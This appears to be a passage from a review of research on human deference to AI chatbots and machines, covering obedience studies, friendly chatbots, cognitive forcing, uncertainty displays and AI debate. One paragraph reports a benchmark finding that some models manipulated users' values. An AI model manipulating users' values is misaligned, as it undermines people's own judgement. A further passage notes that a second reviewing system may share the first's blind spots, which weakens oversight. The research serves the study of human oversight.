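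Bigman and colleagues found in 2022 that people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. This leniency may not extend to an employee who carries out an algorithm's discriminatory recommendation. The participants were judging the source of the decision, and they might be much harsher on a person who could have refused to apply it.

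### People who treat a chatbot as an authority

Outside the laboratory, some people voluntarily put a machine in charge. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations. They looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

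One of the ratings measured "authority projection", which means treating the chatbot as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Telling Claude that it is the expert on a subject counts as mild, and telling it "you know better than me" counts as moderate. In a severe case, the user submits completely, as if to a ruler or a god. Anthropic reports severe cases in about 1 in 3,900 conversations and mild ones in about 1 in 175.

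Moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about 1 in 8,500, which is strange if the scale measures degrees of one thing. The conversation summaries suggest this is because the severe category includes role-play and computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Among 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common pattern was a user treating Claude as an expert or mentor. The next most common was the reverse of what the researchers wanted to find, with users demanding that the chatbot call them master. The model's ratings were usually within one level of those of human raters, but the scale has only four levels. Fewer people probably submit to a chatbot in earnest than the figure of 1 in 3,900 conversations suggests, though the filter that removed irrelevant conversations also discarded about a tenth of the relevant ones.

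Users handed over decisions much more often than they declared obedience. The model classified about 1 in 113 conversations as moderate delegation of significant personal decisions, and about 1 in 6,000 as severe. These users asked what to do or say, often in a romantic relationship, and appeared to send the messages Claude drafted unchanged. Sharma and colleagues point out that such deference can be harmless or harmful, depending on whether the resulting action fits the person's values, which a transcript seldom reveals.

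The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, that someone had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message they then regretted. This is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a message have little reason to report it to the chatbot. In the summaries, which paraphrase what users wrote, some users came back to blame the chatbot ("you made me do stupid things"), and others blamed themselves for ignoring their intuition. As with Milgram's participants, users reported these feelings after the event, so their accounts don't show whether anyone felt less responsible when pressing "send".

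In conversations that already seemed risky, users who treated Claude as an authority more often showed signs of having acted on the conversation. However, the same model made both ratings from the same transcript, and people in a crisis may be more likely both to look for an authority and to act rashly.

Milgram's Experimenter insisted that reluctant Teachers continue, whereas these Claude users asked for instructions, and those who rated such conversations gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. The chatbot could not enforce anything and held no appointed position, so Milgram's theory does little to explain why someone at home would write to it and ask for orders. Treating it as a mentor is easier to explain, because people who think an adviser knows better will ask it what to do. But that does not explain why some of them ask even about choices where only their own wishes matter.

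### Which explanations fit the evidence

Expected accuracy can't fully explain why people defer to machines. Participants who wanted to stop searching radar images continued for several more minutes when a robot urged them to, though it had no information about how much practice they could tolerate. A position of authority isn't enough either, since CompNet had the same powers as Alex Davie but got less compliance. This counts against Milgram's view that people respond mainly to the position. His requirement that people see the authority as legitimate has more support, because Cao and colleagues changed compliance by changing legitimacy. His claim about responsibility hasn't been tested for machines that give orders.

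Awkwardness explains why people found it easier to stop working for a robot, but not why they obeyed the animated character as much as they obeyed a person. In another experiment, people followed an arbitrary rule equally often whether ChatGPT or a person had set it, so human authority is not always stronger.

Trust in the people behind the machine fits more of these results than any other explanation. It would account for the 90% obedience rate in Poland, where participants could assume that psychologists were supervising the robot, and for the many people in Manitoba who renamed files for researchers who said they needed the data. It would also explain why a police department's policy could give a casino's software so much weight in Reno. But none of these experiments measured that trust. Researchers could test the explanation by using the same robot and script with everyone, but telling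 some participants that a university had approved the instructions and others that the robot had generated them and nobody had checked them. If both groups obeyed equally often, the robot would have some authority of its own.

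## Whether identifying with a machine or its makers increases deference

An officer in Jager's position could identify with the face-matching software, with the department that told him to act on its matches, or with the aim of keeping banned people out of the casino. He might dislike the software and still care about the aim, or be loyal to the department but indifferent to the software and the aim. Engaged followership is mainly about sharing an aim, but most of the relevant experiments with machines have studied how people feel about the machine.

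People may not be able to identify with a machine. Seaborn (2025), in *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction*, applies social identity theory to robots and chatbots and argues that they cannot yet take part in group life as people do. Machines are also outside the group "human". But the theory grew out of experiments in which arbitrary labels were enough to create a group. Researchers randomly labelled participants "over-estimators" or "under-estimators", and participants then gave more points to strangers who shared their label. People might similarly favour a chatbot if its name, or the organisation using it, linked it to their own group.

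### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested whether people would keep a rule that cost them money and helped nobody. In December 2025 they recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button and kept the rest. The rule was to press the button only after a minus sign changed to a plus. That took 12 seconds, so keeping the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and participants had to show they understood the payments before they began.

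Suri and colleagues told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 490 that another Prolific user had. The rule was otherwise identical, and 64.3% of the first group followed it, compared with 63.9% of the second. The researchers had predicted more compliance with the human's rule, but their data rule out any difference larger than 6.7 percentage points.

ChatGPT played a small part in this. The researchers already had the rule and asked a version of ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose it, and ChatGPT agreed 45 times. In an earlier pilot, 28% of 291 Prolific users agreed. Participants then read the rule in the researchers' instructions, so some may have been obeying the researchers, regardless of who had supposedly chosen the rule. The money at stake was also less than it seemed, because each person's bonus depended on only one of four tasks, drawn at random.

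After the coins task, participants said whether they would keep the rule if various shares of other people kept it or disapproved of breaking it. These answers could also affect their pay. They then rated how close they felt to ChatGPT and to another Prolific user by sliding two circles together, from 1 (apart) to 11 (almost completely overlapping). The average was 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for the other user. The table splits each group at its median closeness to whoever had set the rule.

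| | ChatGPT's rule: felt close | ChatGPT's rule: felt distant | Person's rule: felt close | Person's rule: felt distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule in the coins task | 66.8% | 61.7% | 65.7% | 62.0% |
| Would keep it if at most 20% disapproved of breaking it | 50.8% | 37.0% | 50.2% | 38.4% |
| Would keep it if more than 80% disapproved | 81.6% | 66.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Would keep it if at most 20% of others did | 51.6% | 35.8% | 53.5% | 40.8% |
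| Would keep it if more than 80% of others did | 70.9% | 60.9% | 73.9% | 65.3% |

Closeness predicted how much people said they would comply with a rule, whether a person or ChatGPT had set it. Each extra point on the closeness scale went with about two more percentage points of stated compliance. But the differences in the coins task itself (top row) were not statistically significant (p = .283 for ChatGPT's rule and .452 for the person's).

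In Suri and colleagues' study, people who felt close to a rule setter were more willing to keep the rule at every level of disapproval, but rising disapproval affected them and people who felt distant about equally. This simpler description fits the figures better than the study's conclusion that people who feel close respond more strongly to what others do and think. With ChatGPT's rule, rising disapproval raised compliance by 31 points among those who felt close and 29 among those who felt distant.

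### What felt closeness may stand for

These results fit the identification account in one respect. If people follow authorities they see as their own, feeling close to a machine should increase compliance as much as feeling close to a person, and the link between closeness and stated compliance was about equally strong for both. But the researchers measured closeness rather than assigning it, so something else could explain the link. They also measured it after the coins task, and giving up $1.20 to follow ChatGPT's rule may make someone feel closer to ChatGPT.

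A general wish to conform is the most plausible alternative explanation. Participants who felt close to the rule setter also believed more firmly that people should follow rules in situations like this one. When ChatGPT set the rule, those who felt close to it averaged 3.45 on a four-point scale, against 2.89 for those who felt distant. That belief is not specific to ChatGPT. Some people may be agreeable, and so report more closeness to anyone and more willingness to follow any rule. The data could help to settle this, since everyone rated their closeness to both ChatGPT and the other Prolific user. If closeness to the other user predicted compliance with ChatGPT's rule as well as closeness to ChatGPT did, agreeableness would be the better explanation. The published analysis uses only the rating of whoever set the rule.

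Perceived competence is less likely to explain compliance with a pointless rule, because such a rule has no right answer for a competent adviser to know. Closeness also predicted stated compliance after the researchers controlled for participants' trust in the rule setter's decisions. With factual advice, though, competence could easily matter more than closeness. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021), people made perceptual judgements with a partner they believed to be a person, a humanoid robot called iCub, or a computer. The robot's advice influenced them most, although all three partners were about equally accurate. If closeness were decisive, we would expect the human partner to have the most influence.

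People familiar with ChatGPT might feel close to it and also be used to doing what it suggests. However, closeness predicted stated compliance just as well when an anonymous stranger set the rule. Regular users of Prolific may feel at home among its other users and be used to following study instructions, but that would be familiarity with research, not with the source of the rule.

A larger study of human rule setters comes closer to testing cause and effect. Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, gave the same coins task to 8,340 Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election. They told some participants that a supporter of their own party had set the rule, and others that a supporter of the opposing party had. Participants felt much closer to their own side, but 52.6% kept a rule set by their own side and 52.3% kept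 one set by the other. Still, 55.7% of those who felt close to the rule setter kept the rule, compared with 50.3% of those who felt distant.

Random assignment therefore changed how close people felt without changing what they did. The researchers still think closeness probably has a causal effect, partly because another experiment found that it increases cooperation. But unlike cooperation, which benefits the other person, following this rule benefited nobody. A tendency both to feel close to people and to follow rules would explain the correlation and why party had no effect on rule-following.

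Reicher and Haslam could object that neither version of the coins task offers a cause to support. A Democrat has no reason to think that waiting for a plus sign helps Democrats. The objection is fair, so the experiments test attachment to a rule setter but provide little evidence about devotion to a shared goal.

IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, describes another experiment, in which people resisted the same restrictions more when political opponents imposed them than when their own side did. They suspected their opponents of wanting to harm or control them, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for those suspicions. So people may follow their own side's rules because they suspect no bad motive, without wanting to support that side. If the same holds for machines, users who think a company built its chatbot to manipulate customers would resist its advice,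 and those without that suspicion would follow it even if they felt no loyalty to the company.

### Friendly chatbots

Researchers can't easily assign people to feel close to a machine, but they can make the machine friendlier. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One question was which non-primates first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot told some participants it was Asian elephants. Each participant saw three right and three wrong answers from the chatbot, and could search the web before choosing.

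About half the participants got answers from a neutral chatbot. The rest got the same answers from a friendly version that used emojis and emotional language, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. Participants rated the friendly version only modestly warmer, at 5.7 out of 7 compared with 4.8, because the neutral one already seemed fairly warm.

When the chatbot was wrong, the friendly style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = .030), though the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to almost four times the odds. The estimate also adjusts for ten other variables, including people's confidence in their answers, which the friendly style could have changed.

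Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only on agreement with wrong answers. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = .057), and the effect across all answers was also not significant (p = .077). If the effect is real, warmth probably makes people readier to accept whatever the chatbot says, with little or no change in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

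Warmth did not significantly affect the accuracy of people's final answers. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also did not change how often people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to agree with wrong answers.

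The experiment also suggests that frequent chatbot use could either increase or reduce deference. Frequent users trusted chatbots more, but they also knew more about how chatbots work. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more tended to answer less accurately, while those who knew more about them tended to answer more accurately.

The researchers did not ask whether people felt the chatbot was on their side, which is different from liking its manner. There is also evidence that a pleasant manner can reduce deference. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), lists an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its errors on a difficult quiz.

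### Advisers that share a user's values

A chatbot that reasons from the user's own values comes closer to what Reicher and Haslam mean by identification. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built such advisers for each of 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas that each set two values against each other, and saw replies from three AI advisers.

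One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. If a participant cared more about kindness to others than about achievement, the first adviser told her to go because being there would show that she cared. The second gave the same advice because it would be good for her reputation. The third appealed to kindness but told her to stay at home, since looking after a friendship also means not exhausting herself. The first adviser matched both her values and the decision they seemed to favour, the second only the decision, and the third only the values.

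When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar problem, 40% of participants chose the one that shared only their values, 31% chose the one that shared both their values and their decision, and 29% chose the one that shared only their decision. The gap between the top two was 8.3 percentage points (p = .006). If people prefer an adviser that seems to be like them, most should have chosen the one that matched on both counts. When two advisers recommended the same decision, whether their reasons matched the participant's values made no significant difference (p = .54).

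Park and colleagues suggest that people want an adviser to show them an alternative they could accept, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes users will think about advice before following it. But the researchers inferred each "favoured" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. A kind person might well have planned to stay at home and prepare, so some of those who chose the third adviser may have agreed with it all along.

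The preference also weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new jobs. The adviser that matched on both counts gained 12.9 points relative to the one that shared only their values (p = .001), leaving no clear favourite. As the machine's role grew, more participants chose no adviser: 12% for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. Shared values were evidently not enough for many participants to let a machine act for them. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse help with consultation or drafting.

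All these choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to follow any advice, so the study shows which adviser people would like to hear from but not whether they would follow its advice. It also cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2026) in which presenting an AI as having values reduced people's reliance on it in writing tasks. Talk of values may make users more cautious by reminding them that a machine has a point of view.

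### An organisation's name behind the advice

Many people meet AI through an organisation they already deal with, such as a bank, a hospital or an employer. Blanchard and colleagues call these systems organisation-backed advisers, and reviewed research on how people respond when such systems make things up. They found few direct studies. Their main table lists 18 experiments and field studies, most of them on general chatbots, search tools or simulated advice. The studies varied features such as explanations, sources, warnings and expressions of uncertainty, but none varied an organisation's name or endorsement, so there are no figures for how much an endorsement adds to reliance on wrong advice.

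The review does describe a legal case that shows why the question matters, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible. A customer may believe an airline's chatbot simply because they assume that the company knows its own policies and has checked what the chatbot tells people. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that marketing can encourage users to treat a system's output as already checked.

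For employees, trust and identification are harder to separate. A nurse may follow her hospital's triage system because she is proud of the hospital or because she assumes its doctors tested the software. In either case, she would defer more to a system that carries the hospital's name. An experiment could separate the two explanations by presenting the same system, with the same stated accuracy, as the work of either her own hospital or an equally respected one. If pride matters, she should accept more wrong advice when the system is presented as her own hospital's, even though she has no reason to think it more accurate. The experiment could also vary the system's stated purpose, such as shorter waits or lower costs, to test whether a shared goal increases deference further.

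There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people to identify more or less with a machine, its makers or its purpose, and then measures whether they follow its wrong or harmful advice. Experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s, which presented a computer as a teammate, may come closest, but they long predate chatbots. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a more recent experiment by Treiman, Ho and Kool, who report that favouritism towards one's own group biases how people train and interact with AI. Their finding leaves open whether this favouritism makes people accept an AI's mistakes.

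People can conform far more to a group they identify with than to outsiders. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors all name the wrong line in a simple visual test before the participant answers. Participants publicly gave the same wrong answer 58% of the time when the actors seemed to belong to their own group, and 8% when they seemed to belong to another. However, those participants answered in front of the group, while someone alone with a chatbot has no group watching.

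## Designing AI systems that invite challenge

Someone alone with a chatbot has no colleague to object, so any prompt to reconsider has to come from the system's design. Competing explanations of deference imply different designs, most of which are still inferences from theory.

If people defer because they stop feeling responsible, the system should make them answerable, for example by asking for a name and a reason before it records a decision. If they defer because they identify with a cause, designers should avoid messages such as "Let's stop fraud together" and keep the affected person in view, perhaps by showing a benefit claimant's circumstances beside the fraud score. These recommendations are inferences. In the closest test, which concerned tone, people agreed with more of a chatbot's wrong answers when it was friendly.

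If awkwardness keeps people from refusing, rejecting advice should take one click and notify nobody. This is also an inference, and the change may not achieve much, because participants in most advice experiments can already reject the machine's answer in private and still accept a lot of wrong advice. Keeping rejection easy also limits how designers can hold people accountable. Requiring a written reason only from people who reject advice makes disagreement harder, so a system that requires reasons should require them for accepting advice too.

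Most studies have tested the advice-weighing account's recommendation to show people when the system is likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues helped people resist an unreliable assistant by revealing the right answer after each conversation, but a company that had the right answers could give them to its users directly. Designers must usually rely on weaker aids, such as asking users for their own answer first, showing the evidence behind the advice, estimating uncertainty, withholding advice in doubtful cases, or adding a second system that disagrees.

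### Thinking before accepting

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think about a question before they can accept a machine's answer. The idea came from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who might otherwise settle on the first plausible diagnosis. In Reno, cognitive forcing would have meant asking Jager to compare the photographs and record his own view before he saw the software's match.

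The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, identifying the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

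When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 48% of choices in the forcing groups matched its suggestion, compared with 64% in the groups that saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing groups chose the right ingredient for these meals more often than the other AI groups (27% against 8%), but less often than people with no AI (49%). When a choice counted as following wrong advice only if the substitute also matched, the rates were 26% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

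Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57% against 56%). Those totals imply that when the AI was right, the forcing groups chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time and the others about 72%. Forcing therefore seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but they rejected enough additional right suggestions to roughly cancel out the additional wrong ones they caught.

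Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, which was true when they counted both the ingredient and its substitute. For the ingredient alone, the detailed results show similar gains. When the advice was wrong, correct answers rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among people who don't.

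Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Explaining only part of the AI's solution reduced over-reliance, presumably because people had to work out the rest.

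How much AI advice influences people also depends on when they see it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews most influenced people who saw the summary before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. But opinions of a product have no right answer, so this shows that the AI had less influence on them, not that they judged its summaries better.

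### Explanations and evidence

An explanation could help people find the flaw in wrong advice, or it could make the advice more convincing. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of explanation with 208 people. Participants considered eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

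One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. A second group also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, such as a conflict between two documents. Everyone could open the documents the AI had used.

Explanations made no significant difference to how much right or wrong advice people followed. Participants found reasons for the verdict more useful than the verdict alone, but both kinds of explanation reduced checking. Participants opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time when they had an explanation, compared with 83% when they had none. The explanations did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Similarly, richer displays led car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' study to accept more of both.

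Warren and colleagues think the documents helped people judge the AI whichever explanation they saw. The experiment can't confirm this, because every group had access to the documents. It does suggest that people will read evidence if it is nearby. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas participants in earlier studies followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Welzel and Vincent cite research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in right and wrong answers alike. Clickable sources instead encouraged people to rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

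### Stated uncertainty

A system can also show users how uncertain its answers are. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the most uncertain words.

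None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or the time they took. The table shows how often people followed right and wrong advice in this experiment and the two before it. Rows can be compared only within the same experiment, and the discrimination scores (*d*′) are rough calculations from group averages.

| Experiment and design | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | *d*′ |
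|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: suggestion shown immediately | about 72% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Buçinca and colleagues: cognitive forcing | about 67% | 48% | 0.5 |
| Warren and colleagues: verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 1.0 |
| Warren and colleagues: reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 1.0 |
| Warren and colleagues: reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: no uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |
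| Villavicencio and colleagues: one score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: a score for each step | 82% | 52% | 0.9 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: uncertain words highlighted | 89% | 57% | 1.0 |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Scoring each step left agreement unchanged, but participants checked outside sources less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The single score seems to have made people worse at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones, though chance could explain that.

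The displays may have failed because the scores were a poor guide to the errors. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. People do respond to such figures. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the verdict 63% of the time when the AI's certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Because the researchers had balanced the claims to make certainty unrelated to whether the verdict was right, relying less on low-certainty verdicts did not help participants catch errors.

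A reliability rating that tracks errors should be more useful than one that doesn't, which may be why the ratings helped the 72 doctors in the trial score higher. Villavicencio and colleagues report that wording also mattered in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedged answers, where "I'm not sure, but..." worked better than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

### Systems that decline to advise

A system that can recognise its doubtful cases could withhold advice on them. Suppose it would be right in 80 of 100 cases overall, but in only 8 of the 20 it finds doubtful. If it withholds advice on those 20, the rest of its advice is right in 72 of 80 cases, or 90%. But users then have to decide the 20 doubtful cases themselves. Someone who accepts all the advice they get will do better than they would with advice on every case only if they get more than 8 of those 20 right.

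A rule that withholds weak matches helps only if the system gives its false matches low scores. The casino's software rated the false match with Killinger at 100%, so such a rule would not have protected him.

When an AI withholds some advice, people also have to accept the advice it still gives. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For one group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, while the other group always received advice. Both groups received a recommendation on the last two decisions.

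The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were. Among the roughly one quarter who rated their financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes withheld advice accepted 53.3% of the final recommendations, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% when the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 73.4% when it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Confident users accepted fewer recommendations over time when the AI always advised them, and occasionally withholding advice seems to have prevented that decline.

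Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort, because confident users found the advice less demanding to deal with when the AI sometimes withheld it. But they estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point difference. The constant adviser may instead have annoyed confident users. On the two decisions where the first group got no advice, the constant adviser recommended a different answer even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements reduced acceptance later.

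The experiment can't show whether silence helps users tell good advice from bad, because all the advice was sound and the silences were random. Confident users accepted more of the advice, which was right in this case but would be harmful if the remaining advice contained errors.

Users may also need permission to suspend judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to say they didn't know after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. A system could offer "not sure" alongside "accept" and "reject", though that would help only if someone then looked into the case.

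### A second system that disagrees

Two AI systems can argue opposite sides of a question for a person to decide. AI safety researchers call this debate, and hope it will let people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI debate helps people answer questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the risks of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two answers, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

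In every debate, one side is right and the other is wrong, so people can't do better simply by becoming more willing to accept or reject advice. The improvement must come from telling good arguments from bad ones, or from luck. But the debate group started ten points lower than the other group, which gave it more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, it had about 90 members, too few to show that its final score of 57.6% is better than guessing or than the other group's 48.8%.

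*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people more than a single AI adviser did, this time in assessing claims about COVID-19. People who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most, so debate may be less useful for those who most need correcting.

Following a debate takes more effort than accepting an answer, and in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each debate ran to as many as 600 words. Debate also depends on the two systems taking opposite sides. A second system that only reviews the first and shares its blind spots will often agree with its mistakes, and Mishra's car buyers accepted more wrong advice when two assessments agreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) says that researchers know little about how pressure from several AI advisers affects individual decisions.

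### Sarkar's case for AI that challenges its users

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar argues that AI tools shift people's work from producing material to judging what the tools produce. Most tools do little to help with that judgement, because their makers design them to complete whatever task the user sets. Sarkar proposes making disagreement a normal part of working with AI, with the tool acting as a "provocateur" that points out weak arguments, hidden assumptions and alternative views. He hopes this will strengthen people's critical thinking as well as improve their immediate work.

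Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

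The abstract says that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". That is true only in comparison with the "what if" exercise. People who answered the questions did not miss significantly fewer errors than people who did neither exercise. Their feedback was the most accurate on average, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people who did neither. Those two results are hard to reconcile, so the experiment gives little support to either exercise. None of the exercises significantly increased overall mental workload. Participants found doing both the most helpful, but that did not significantly reduce over-reliance either.

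Some evidence is more favorable to Sarkar's proposal. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that prompted people to reason about a language model's answers made them better at spotting flawed claims. The effect of a challenge evidently depends on its details.

One objection is that people dislike being slowed down. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a review of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), designers tried AI tools that deliberately made their work less smooth. One designer, who had copied the AI's output word for word when nothing got in the way, rejected every form of friction. People who copy AI output like this have the most to gain from being challenged, but they may also be the first to switch to a tool that doesn't challenge them.

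Moderate friction may avoid some of this resistance. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research on brief pauses and clarifying questions, which found that people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much. It also reports that well-explained delays can help people tell right advice from wrong.

A more serious objection is that people who challenge a good system may make worse decisions. When a question has only two possible answers, overriding the system beats accepting all its advice only if

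share of wrong advice rejected / share of right advice rejected > share of advice that is right / share that is wrong

To be more accurate than a system that is right 80% of the time, people must reject its wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject its right advice. If the system is right 95% of the time, they must reject wrong advice at more than 19 times the rate. In the medical experiment, people who were not shown the AI's uncertainty rejected about 48% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.8. This raised their accuracy well above 50%, because the AI was wrong half the time. With the same ratio, they would have been less accurate than any AI that was right more than about 74% of the time.

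A challenge from an AI is also advice, and it can be wrong. A provocateur that raises doubts about everything would talk some people out of mistakes and others out of correct answers they were sure of, as the assistant did in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. It should do less harm if it asks questions or points to evidence without pressing for a conclusion, though the weak results of Sarkar's own experiment show that questions are not always enough.

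Sarkar could reply that accuracy on today's task isn't all that matters, because people who never question a good system may lose the ability to notice when it fails. That is plausible, but the experiments on forcing, explanations, uncertainty and silence lasted from about 15 minutes to an hour, too short to show whether friction preserves skills. For now, the evidence supports saving challenges for cases where an error is likely or would do serious harm, because a useful objection is more likely to be worth the false alarms there.

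### What developers ask of their models

Chatbot companies have published guidance on how far their models should encourage people to think for themselves. OpenAI (2026), in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists human agency among the five values its models should follow. But it makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and treats instructions as normally the clearest sign of what people value. A user who asks for a direct answer should therefore usually get one, which leaves little room for requiring every user to guess before seeing the chatbot's answer.

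In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The company accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

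This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem of wrong advice. The person who only wants working code would endorse relying on Claude when the code is right and would want to know when it is wrong, but there may be no way for either of them to tell.

Some published tests cover parts of this guidance. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) scores models' replies to simulated users on six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. Anthropic also analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that people had handed over their judgement, but it did not compare models with and without the guidance.

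Both tests examine conversations without measuring how much right and wrong advice people then follow. A model could score well by ending each reply with a reminder that the decision is the user's, even if the reminder didn't help anyone judge its advice. To measure the effect on people's judgment, researchers could randomly assign them to the same model with or without instructions to support independent thinking, plant errors in some of its answers, and compare how much right and wrong advice each group accepts.

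## Organising work so that people can overrule a machine

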